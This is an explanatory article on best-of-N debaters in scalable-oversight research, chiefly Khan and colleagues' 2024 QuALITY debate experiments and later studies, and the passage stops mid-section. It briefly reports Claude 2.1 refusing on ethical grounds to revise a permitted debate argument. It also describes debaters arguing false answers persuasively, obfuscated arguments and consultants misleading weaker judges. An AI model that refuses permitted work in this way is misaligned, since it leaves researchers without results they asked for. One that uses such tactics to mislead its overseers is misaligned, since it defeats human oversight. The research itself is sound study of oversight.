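# Best-of-N debaters: making AI debaters more persuasive at inference time

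## What is a best-of-N debater, and how does it choose its arguments?

A best-of-N debater is a language model that argues one side of a debate by drafting N arguments on each turn and submitting the best one. A second model, standing in for the judge, scores the drafts to decide which is best. This makes the debater more persuasive without changing the model itself, by using more computation when the model is used (at inference time). The experimenter sets the amount of computation by choosing N. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used such debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* to test whether a judge who knows less than the debaters judges more accurately as the debaters become more persuasive.

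### Supervising a model one cannot check

Khan and colleagues' question belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Developers train chat models largely on people's ratings of their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't, training rewards a model for sounding truthful whether or not it is. Bowman (2023) described the goal in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* as using language models to reliably answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer.

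In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving part of the checking to a second model. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

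"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller might never have thought about passports, but to win, each agent has to bring up whatever damages the other's answer. The judge only has to settle the last point still in dispute.

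Irving and colleagues also analysed debate with an idealised judge, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, its running time stays manageable as problems grow). Such a judge can settle the problems in the class NP when shown one answer with its supporting evidence. If two perfect players debate before it, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is much larger. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. They keep splitting the disputed half in this way, and soon they disagree only about whether one number is prime, which the judge can check.

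Nobody expects people and language models to play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues treated their central claim as an empirical one that can fail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describes the obfuscated argument, in which the dishonest debater's reasoning has a flaw somewhere but the opponent can only guess where, and so can't show it to the judge without finding it first.

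Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for measuring whether an opposing debater helps the judge. A single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. The consultant's answer is wrong half the time, so the judge starts from even odds, as in a debate. They intended it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains models on people's ratings. It is harsher than ordinary use, because working chatbots are not told to defend a wrong answer half the time. Still, the situation is common. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something structured like a consultancy.

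### A story the judge cannot read

Khan and colleagues needed debaters who knew more than the judge, on questions whose answers the experimenters could look up afterwards. Like Michael and colleagues, they hid the text from the judge. Their questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and are about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. A typical story is about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The debaters can read the whole story, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and what the debaters write. Because the stories are fictional and mostly decades old, general knowledge is little help in answering the questions.

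The debaters have more information than the judge because the judge can't see the text. The judge may be as capable as the debaters, and in many of the experiments it was the same model, GPT-4-Turbo.

To get hard but fair questions, Khan and colleagues kept those that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous, but that fewer than half of the annotators had answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story. QuALITY supplies four answers to each question, of which they used the correct one and the wrong one that annotators had marked as the best distractor. A tempting wrong answer helps because models trained with RLHF tend to give up when they have to defend something plainly false, and a long story usually contains a few lines that seem to support the distractor.

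A debate lasts three rounds. In each round the two debaters write simultaneously, so each can see the earlier rounds but not the other's current argument. The prompts steer them towards an opening statement, then a critique of the opponent, then a rebuttal. Each argument can have at most 150 words, which limits the transcript to 900. A consultant gets 300 words a turn because it has no opponent. Without these limits the comparison would have meant little, because the model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse.

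A debater could still make up its own story, and a judge without the text could not detect this. Khan and colleagues therefore had the debaters put quotations inside tags. A program checks whether each quotation exactly matches part of the original story, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It marks matching quotations as verified and all others as unverified, and the prompt instructs the judge to trust only verified ones. Under the early prompts, the model judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The marks began to affect its verdicts only after Khan and colleagues made the instructions much more explicit.

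String matching can confirm that a quotation appears in the story, but not what it means in context. In one debate that Khan and colleagues published, the question is what part a character called Teena plays in the first two chapters. Debater A answers that she joins her friend Eddie on a hike to prospect for uranium, and that they find no trace of radioactivity but end with a pleasant lunch. Debater B answers that Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes, and quotes him explaining them. Debater A replies that Eddie gives this explanation at dinner, well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking for it. A judge who had heard only Debater B would have had no obvious reason to doubt that the quotation supported B's answer.

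### From N drafts to one argument

The label bo16 denotes a debater with N = 16. Every time it has to submit an argument, the following happens.

1. The debater, which has the story, its assigned answer and the transcript so far, writes its drafts. It runs at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that governs how much the drafts differ from one another. A debater with N = 1 runs at 0.4.
2. A filter rejects drafts shorter than 70 or longer than 150 words. To have enough left over, Khan and colleagues sampled three drafts for each place, 48 in all for bo16. If too few pass, rejected drafts fill the remaining places, with the over-long ones cut to size.
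3. A program strips out the debater's private reasoning, which the judge never sees, and checks the quotations.
4. Each surviving draft goes into the transcript next to a dummy reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
5. The preference model reads the result. This is GPT-4-Turbo with instructions much like the judge's and no access to the story. It has to answer with a single letter, A or B, and the draft's score is the log probability it gives to the debater's letter. If that letter is not among its five likeliest outputs, the score is −100, which in practice rules the draft out.
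6. The draft with the highest score enters the debate, and the program discards the others.

A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 0 means certainty and more negative numbers mean less confidence. In Khan and colleagues' example, Debater A argues that the narrator of a story does not see Ildwar Gorb, whom he suspects of being a fraud, as a hero. One draft scores −0.00015, a probability of about 99.985%, and wins over another that scores −0.0476, or about 95.4%. The remaining doubt is about 300 times larger for the losing draft, at 4.6% compared with 0.015%.

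The scores are probably this close to certainty partly because the dummy reply contains no real rebuttal. A dummy is needed because the debaters write simultaneously, so no real reply exists when the drafts are scored. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) had used the same selection rule with a similar dummy. From round two onwards, the preference model's input includes the real exchange so far, but the opponent's next reply is still missing. The model scores each draft on how convincing it is now, so a bold claim can score highest even if the opponent will refute it in the next round.

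Khan and colleagues found that the sixteen scores varied much more when the debater was defending the wrong answer, so selection had a wider range to choose from. A wrong answer can be argued badly in many ways, and best-of-N discards most of the bad attempts.

### Critique-and-refinement

Khan and colleagues tried a second way to strengthen an argument, called cN, in which the debater rewrites a draft after reading criticism of it. A critic model that can read the story writes N short critiques of the draft, each with at most two bullet points. It mainly looks for better quotations, but it also points out repeated or unverified ones and passages that accidentally help the other side. Another preference model then judges whether each critique is helpful, answering yes or no. The critique with the highest log probability for "yes" goes back to the debater, which rewrites its argument.

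A debater can combine the two methods. One labelled bo4 c8 writes four arguments and keeps the best, collects eight critiques of it and keeps the most helpful, then writes four revisions and keeps the best. This takes 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 writing calls (in general, 2 × boN + cN), the same number as bo16. The count excludes scoring calls and the extra drafts that the word filter uses up. With the same number of writing calls, plain best-of-N produced a more persuasive debater.

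Critics also caused problems. A debater on the wrong side was more likely to concede when it couldn't answer the criticism. Some debaters mentioned the critique in their revised argument, which would have revealed its existence to the judge, so Khan and colleagues had to reject any draft containing the word "critique". Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument, in which case the original was kept.

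### How hard best-of-16 pushes

Best-of-N makes high-scoring arguments more likely, but it can only select arguments that the debater would sometimes have written anyway. Suppose all the arguments a debater might write are ranked by score, with position u running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking. The best of N drafts falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so selection multiplies the likelihood of an argument at position u by N × u^(N−1). For N = 16, the very best arguments become 16 times as likely, and an argument in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

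On average, the argument a best-of-N debater chooses ranks above a fraction N/(N+1) of the debater's own output. For N = 16, that is 16/17, or the 94th percentile. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain this simply in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If sixteen of seventeen random arguments go to the best-of-16 debater and one goes to an ordinary debater, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best-of-16 debater holds the best one 16 times in 17. Ties can only lower this figure, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove that N/(N+1) is an upper bound.

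Researchers usually state the pressure as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the arguments that selection picks, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. Averaging log(N × u^(N−1)) in this way gives the standard formula:

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

For N = 16, that is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) notes that accepting the first draft that falls in some chosen set produces a divergence equal to minus the log of the set's probability. Best-of-16 therefore produces about the same divergence as accepting the first draft that lands in the top 16%.

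The formula is exact when no output has any probability of occurring twice, a condition that the OpenAI post states but much later work leaves out. A language model has a finite number of possible outputs, so it never quite meets this condition, and Beirami and colleagues proved that for such models the formula is an upper bound. The bound can be very loose. If a model can give only two equally likely answers, selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with N. They also proved that the error is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability that two independent drafts are identical. For N = 16 that is 480 times a probability that must be tiny for arguments of a hundred words at a temperature of 0.8, so 1.84 nats is effectively exact for debaters. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment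 In Large Language Models*, later extended the bound to other measures of divergence.

A divergence of 1.84 nats is modest by the standards of training. When OpenAI's researchers trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation, they could typically reach about 10 nats before the quality they really cared about began to fall. Best-of-N would need an N of around 60,000 to get that far, because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Doubling N from 16 to 32 adds about 0.66 nats. A debater selects afresh in each of three rounds, however, and the divergences add up to about 5.5 nats over a whole debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness levelled off beyond bo16, although they had also raised the temperature to 1.0 for bo32 and suspected that this had made the drafts too varied.

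These figures measure distance from the debater at a temperature of 0.8, but the bo1 debater that the best-of-N debater competes against runs at 0.4, so the two differ in temperature as well as N. The 94th percentile refers to the preference model's ranking of the sixteen drafts, and a human judge might rank them quite differently.

### The same treatment for both sides

Both debaters get the same prompt, except for the answer each has to defend. The same preference model scores both debaters' arguments by the probability it gives to the answer that debater is defending. No step requires knowing which answer is correct.

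Khan and colleagues tried to help the debater on the wrong side by giving it tips on how to deceive. The judge's accuracy went up, but usually because debaters who knew they were defending a falsehood admitted it. If the wrong side confessed every time, the judge would score 100%, but the method would be useless for questions whose answer nobody knows, because nobody could tell which debater should get the tips. Giving the debaters different prompts might also create small differences in style that a judge could learn to use to spot the liar.

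Khan and colleagues tuned their debaters for persuasiveness, the rate at which the judge picks a debater's answer, rather than for the judge's accuracy. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they had each debater argue both sides of every question and averaged the results. They also had the model judge read each transcript twice, with the answers in swapped positions, because such judges tend to favour one position regardless of the arguments. Conceding on the wrong side lowers a debater's persuasiveness, whereas a measure based on accuracy would reward it.

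The experimenters use the correct answers only at the end, to score the judge's verdicts. The selection rule therefore works the same way whether a debater is defending a true answer or a false one. If it still leads judges towards the truth, the reason must lie in the debate itself. The story may contain better quotations for the correct side, or the opponent may expose flaws in the incorrect side's case.

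## Did more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

More persuasive debaters made language model judges more accurate on questions about stories the judges could not read. People also judged more accurately after reading debates, but the experiments with people do not show how much best-of-N contributed.

### Debate against consultancy and no help

Khan and colleagues compared the protocols with best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and consultant. The judge was either GPT-4-Turbo or a person.

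| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | not measured |

Without help, the model judge did no better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between that score and the score of a judge who could read the story, while consultancy closed less than 15%. Debate also beat consultancy on a larger set of 400 questions, including when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

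The highest accuracy that human judges could have reached is uncertain. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had got right, so people with the story would probably have scored well above the 89% that annotators who could read the text had scored on QuALITY's hard questions. The human judges' 88% was therefore probably further from the maximum than a comparison with 89% suggests.

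### Putting debaters on a scale

These figures show that debate helps, but not that more persuasive debaters help more. To test whether they do, Khan and colleagues needed debaters of many strengths and a way to rank them. They started with the win rate, averaged over both sides of each question as before. A debater that wins more than half the time is more persuasive than its opponent.

A win rate depends on who the opponent was, so they converted win rates into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first one's predicted win rate is:

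win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Only differences between ratings matter, so the rating of Claude 2.1 without best-of-N was set to zero. Best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 across the three model judges, so its predicted win rate against plain Claude 2.1 is 1/(1 + 10^(−141/400)), or about 69%.

The ratings came from a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four base models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the older Claude 1.3) with varying amounts of best-of-N and critique-and-refinement. Khan and colleagues used a Swiss-style format, in which each round pairs debaters that have similar records and have not yet met. They stopped after four rounds and 40 matches, compared with the 190 needed to match every pair. In each match, the debaters argued both sides of 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo later judged the same transcripts.

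Each debater also received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. Unlike the overall rating, these two require an answer key. The gap between them measures how much it helps a debater to argue for the correct answer. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy predicted by the Elo formula depends only on this gap. The predicted accuracy is 50% with no gap and 76% with a gap of 200 points.

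### Accuracy rose with persuasiveness

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended correct answers, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge's accuracy correlated strongly with the debaters' overall ratings. Given the formula, a larger advantage for the correct side more or less implies higher accuracy, so the second result is mainly a check that the pattern holds for questions that weren't used to calculate the ratings.

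A developer could raise the debaters' overall rating even on questions that nobody can answer, and if the correlation held there, judges' accuracy would rise too. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that training models to win debates might make their answers more truthful.

Raising N made debaters more persuasive without changing the base model. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, best-of-16 GPT-3.5-Turbo beat plain GPT-3.5-Turbo 77% of the time, and best-of-4 Claude 2.1 beat plain Claude 2.1 60% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model, gained less. Its best-of-16 version won 53% of the time against best-of-4 and 50.4% against best-of-8. Khan and colleagues put the plateau after best-of-16, but on these figures there was little left to gain after best-of-8.

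Critique-and-refinement hardly helped GPT-4-Turbo. With sixteen critiques, the model beat its plain version only 50.4% of the time and lost to best-of-4 57% of the time. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful critique is harder for these models than recognising a good argument.

### More persuasive consultants misled the judge

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Increasing N helped consultants defending incorrect answers more than those defending correct ones.

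An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a judge believes correct consultants 90% of the time and incorrect ones 70% of the time. The judge is then right 90% of the time with correct consultants and 30% of the time with incorrect ones, for an average of 60%. If best-of-N raises these rates of belief to 95% and 85%, both kinds of consultant become more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy drops to 55%.

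Khan and colleagues attribute the uneven gain to RLHF. In their account, models trained this way already argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones, so selection adds little when a consultant defends the correct answer but lets it try deceptive approaches when it defends the incorrect one. The judge does not know which kind of consultant it is facing, and a consultant that always won would leave the judge at exactly 50% accuracy. Khan and colleagues' downward trend lines are based partly on this calculated point, which they added to the measured data.

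In the debate tournament, the correct side gained more from best-of-N, even though the drafts for the incorrect side also varied more in quality. Best-of-N strengthens both debaters, so an incorrect debater that finds a misleading quotation faces an opponent that has also chosen its best argument from sixteen.

### People as judges

For the human study, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through an annotation company and trained them on easy questions about magazine articles, whose answers they could see afterwards. They kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with the others' and who explained their decisions well. They did not select people by accuracy on hard questions, because someone supervising a superhuman model would have no answer key. The final test used 47 questions and produced 953 judgements.

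In the static half of the protocols, a human judge read a finished transcript and gave a verdict. In the interactive half, the judge could question the models between rounds. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both forms (p = 0.001 for static, p = 0.048 for interactive), but being able to ask questions did not make them more accurate in debates. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

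People also had a better sense of when they were right. They gave their confidence in each answer, from 5% to 95%, and tended to be underconfident after debates. In static debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places and was still more than 98% confident. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. Each person had read a separately generated debate, so pooling may have reduced the effect of bad debates as well as careless judging.

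Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgements and assigned one or more causes to each. In debates, the correct debater had used its evidence badly in 67% of wrong judgements, often by missing a decisive quotation. It had not properly answered its opponent in 26%, and the judge had misread or overlooked something in 25%. In consultancy, the main problem was the judge's failure to get the incorrect consultant to reveal the evidence against its answer, which occurred in 74% of wrong judgements. When no such evidence appears, the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists.

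Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters were limiting accuracy, so better debaters should help. But best-of-N is poorly suited to fixing missed quotations, because the preference model has no access to the story and can't detect when all sixteen drafts omit the decisive passage.

### How much of the gain came from best-of-N?

The debaters differed in base model as well as in N, and base model predicted Elo better than N did. Best-of-16 GPT-3.5-Turbo won only 42% of the time against plain Claude 2.1 when GPT-4-Turbo judged. Some of the correlation between rating and accuracy must therefore come from stronger models being better debaters. N still mattered, since best-of-8 Claude 2.1 ranked above plain GPT-4-Turbo with all three model judges. Accuracy also rose with persuasiveness when Khan and colleagues looked only at the best-of-N versions of those two models.

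The size of the gain also depended on which model chose the drafts. In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was both preference model and judge. When GPT-4-Base, a version without chat training, chose the drafts instead, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as judge was lower and rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. This comparison is rough, because Khan and colleagues reused the ratings from the original tournament. The gain was not just an artefact of using one model in both roles, since accuracy also rose with persuasiveness for the two judges that had not chosen any drafts. Still, the effect of changing the preference model matters for human oversight, because any model that stands in for a person will have somewhat different preferences from that person.

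The experiments with human judges provide little evidence about the effect of N. Before the final test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with people. The first used an earlier GPT-4 model without best-of-N or critiques, and later ones used GPT-4-Turbo with N = 4 or N = 16. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% in all eight experiments, and was 88% in the final test, which had the most heavily optimised debaters. Each experiment used different questions, and some had only 16, so an improvement of a few points could have gone unnoticed, though a large one probably would not have.

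Khan and colleagues found lower human accuracy with two weaker debaters, best-of-4 Claude 2.1 (Elo 79) and best-of-16 GPT-3.5-Turbo (Elo −60). This fits the idea that persuasive debaters help people, but both weaker debaters used a different base model from the strong debater, and one had the same N of 16. The two also gave very similar results despite being 139 Elo points apart, which suggests that people and model judges find different things persuasive. None of the ten human experiments had people judge the same model at N = 1 and N = 16 on the same questions, which would isolate the effect of best-of-N.

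A small replication also suggests that debate can work well without best-of-N. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the published code on 40 questions with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and N set to 1. The judge scored 82.5% with debate, 40% with no help and 85% with the story. With consultants, it scored 97.5% when they were correct and 32.5% when they were not, which averages 65% (Fleming's table gives 57.5%, apparently by mistake). These results make it unlikely that best-of-N accounts for most of debate's benefit. They don't show that N = 1 is as good as N = 16, because with so few questions the debate score could easily be off by six points or more.

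### Why the truth had an edge

Much of the advantage seems to have come from quotations that the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues ran best-of-16 debates with only quotations, with only the debaters' own arguments, and with both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because the incorrect side could lie more easily without quotations. Khan and colleagues still kept both in the main experiments, since bare quotations are hard for people to follow and real models don't communicate that way.

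Quotations may explain how selecting for persuasiveness could favour the truth. Best-of-N debaters used more verified quotations on average than plain ones, whichever base model they used. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations, and the story contained the answer to every question, so the correct side usually had better passages to quote. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

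Rebuttal seems to have mattered less, at least to model judges. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six, model judges were most accurate after one or two. Debaters can't rebut each other in a one-round debate, because both sides write at once. Much of the benefit in these experiments may therefore have come from seeing both sides' best evidence. Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work for a different reason, that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

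The debaters' training may also have helped the judges. RLHF encourages honesty, and judges can more easily reject a falsehood when a model argues for it half-heartedly. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate might work less well with models inclined to deceive.

In these experiments, a debater counts as lying when it defends the answer marked incorrect. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that a debater must also believe the claim is false to be lying. A debater that sincerely believed a wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. This distinction rarely matters on QuALITY, because GPT-4-Turbo answers 92.5% of the questions correctly when it has the story, so a debater assigned the incorrect answer is usually arguing against the one it would have chosen.

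Carro and colleagues separated belief from truth by using questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They discarded any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 of 300. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed.

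Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without being told what the debater believed. It preferred the arguments that went against the debater's beliefs and rated them clearer and more relevant. So the arguments that won debates were not the ones that looked better on their own. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may take more elaborate argument, but they base this on research on people and doubt how far it applies to models.

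The result from Carro and colleagues is limited evidence about debate. The judge picked the same side in about 85% of repeated simultaneous debates on a question, whoever was arguing, which the researchers take as a sign that its own beliefs played a large part. If the judge shares many of the debaters' beliefs, a debater arguing sincerely will often be telling the judge what it already thinks. The questions also had no correct answers, so the study could not measure accuracy. If arguing sincerely does give debaters an advantage, debate will favour the truth only where the debaters know it.

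### The dispute over scope

When the paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented on the forum LessWrong that he liked it but found its abstract overstated. The abstract said that debate "consistently helps" models and people answer questions, without mentioning that all the questions came from one dataset and that the debaters had a text the judge lacked. Greenblatt considered this a narrow test. The judge was meant to be as intelligent as the debaters but less informed, whereas future supervisors may also be worse at reasoning. As he understood it, debate had also failed on other tasks. If so, the paper had found a setting where debate works, which is a weaker result than choosing a setting in advance and seeing debate succeed there.

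Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, largely agreed. He confirmed that debate had not helped in earlier trials without a hidden text, but called those trials weak evidence because they had lasted only a few weeks. He also said that in the main comparison debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly as a judge and showed no clear signal for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that debate helped "consistently".

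Valentine promised to revise the abstract, and the final version of the paper limits the claim to "the QuALITY comprehension task" and adds that the judges are otherwise as capable as the debaters. The 2024 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning still have the original wording. The revision does not limit the finding about persuasiveness to QuALITY, although Valentine said that they had tested it only on that dataset and that he would like someone to try others.

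## Does the effect survive when the judge can see the whole problem?

The effect largely disappeared in the two studies that tested for it, both from 2024. In both, the judge could read the whole problem, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judge's accuracy little or not at all. Other studies, including the most detailed ones from 2026, compared debate with other protocols while keeping the debaters the same, so they show which judges debate helps but not whether best-of-N would make it help more.

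### Missing facts and hard reasoning

In Khan and colleagues' main experiments, the judge faced an information gap because the debaters could read a story that it could not. A verified quotation closes part of that gap by giving the judge a fact it was missing. A judge faces a capability gap when it can see the whole problem but reasons less well than the debaters. Quotations help little with this second gap. If one debater says a program will fail on a certain input and the other says it won't, the judge has to work through the program to find out who is right, which is the kind of work it does badly.

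Debate also has a higher baseline to beat when the judge can see the whole problem. Without the story, the judge could only guess, so almost any reliable information would improve its accuracy. A judge that can see a maths problem may be able to solve it alone, and debate is only worth having if it improves on that. Khan and colleagues point out that such a judge can also ignore the debaters and answer from its own knowledge.

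On questions that require hard reasoning, a debater can also use an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can locate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give the example of a huge number that is hard to factor. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing where the factors are. Barnes and Christiano found that people could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions in their debates between humans. Story questions don't test this problem, because both debaters can search the whole text for the passage that refutes a false claim.

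Theorists have found rules that avoid the problem for some questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob either disputes one of them or shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers don't support it although she says they do. A random paper from her two thirds therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of exposing her. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find that error, but he can win by pointing out how sensitive her conclusion is. The guarantee therefore covers only claims that can be broken down in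 a way that is less sensitive to errors, which excludes a long proof in which every step must hold.

### Early results without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues report in an appendix that debate failed when they tried it without a hidden text. They first had GPT-4 argue for each of two answers to a GPT-4 judge, using ten benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On nine of the ten, the judge was less accurate than GPT-4 answering alone with the best of several prompts. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

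GPT-4 could already answer more than 70% of the questions in these benchmarks, which left little room for debate to help. Khan and colleagues therefore tried GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%, but the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively. They also gave the GPT-4 debaters a weaker judge, Claude 2, but debate did not improve its accuracy on tasks such as MMLU either. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with newer models.

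*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, reports a much larger test, with nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three tasks, the judge could not see the source text. In five, which covered maths, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth added images. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B.

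Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues warn that this is a low bar, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A harder comparison is with a judge that answers the question without a debate. On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than without it (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

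Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no capability gap with the debaters. With those two judges, debate brought a small benefit or none. They suspect that the judges had been trained to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates, in which case training them to judge might raise the scores.

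### Persuasiveness without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues also repeated the persuasiveness test, giving Elo ratings to five debaters: the four models without selection, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged each one-round debate. When the text was hidden from the judge, higher-rated debaters made the judge more accurate, as they had in the earlier QuALITY experiments. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy hardly varied between debaters. Debaters were still more persuasive on the correct side, but this advantage did not clearly grow with their rating, whereas on QuALITY it had.

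Best-of-4 seemed to raise Gemini Pro 1.5's rating, yet judges were about as accurate as when it submitted its first draft. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for training models by debate, because best-of-N is meant to approximate such training. But best-of-4 is a weak test of heavier selection. Choosing among four drafts produces a KL divergence from the original model of at most 0.64 nats, about a third of the figure for best-of-16. Gemini Pro 1.5 also picked the winning draft itself, by comparing the four directly, so its choices may not have suited the three weaker judges.

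The second study, *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024), used 100 school maths word problems from the benchmark GSM8K and generated a wrong answer with a supporting proof for each. Seven models debated one another in single-round debates before four judges. Debate did slightly better than consultancy but did not consistently beat a judge working alone, and judges were no more accurate with higher-rated debaters.

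Oddly, all four judges, including GPT-4o itself, ranked GPT-4o as a debater below GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the other three also ranked it below the older Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as a judge, sided most often with itself, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with Llama 2 13B. Panickssery and colleagues take this as some evidence that judges prefer models similar to themselves. The debaters' persuasiveness did not come from skill at maths, so it is unsurprising that it did not lead the judges to the right answers. The result shows that a debater can win over a weak judge without arguing well. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if one capable debater chose the best of many drafts, because the debaters differed in model and not in N.

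In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment varied N on code, logic and proof tasks, but it measured how often the selected solution was correct, not how accurately the judge decided.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) repeats the comparison of protocols with far stronger models, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then speak for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the paper's version of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution with no critic present. Neither model has to defend an assigned answer, so consultancy is a fairer baseline here than in the earlier studies.

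They scored the judges by macro-F1, which is harder to inflate than accuracy when most solutions are correct. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of approved solutions that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose six out of ten solutions are correct and a judge approves all ten. Its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

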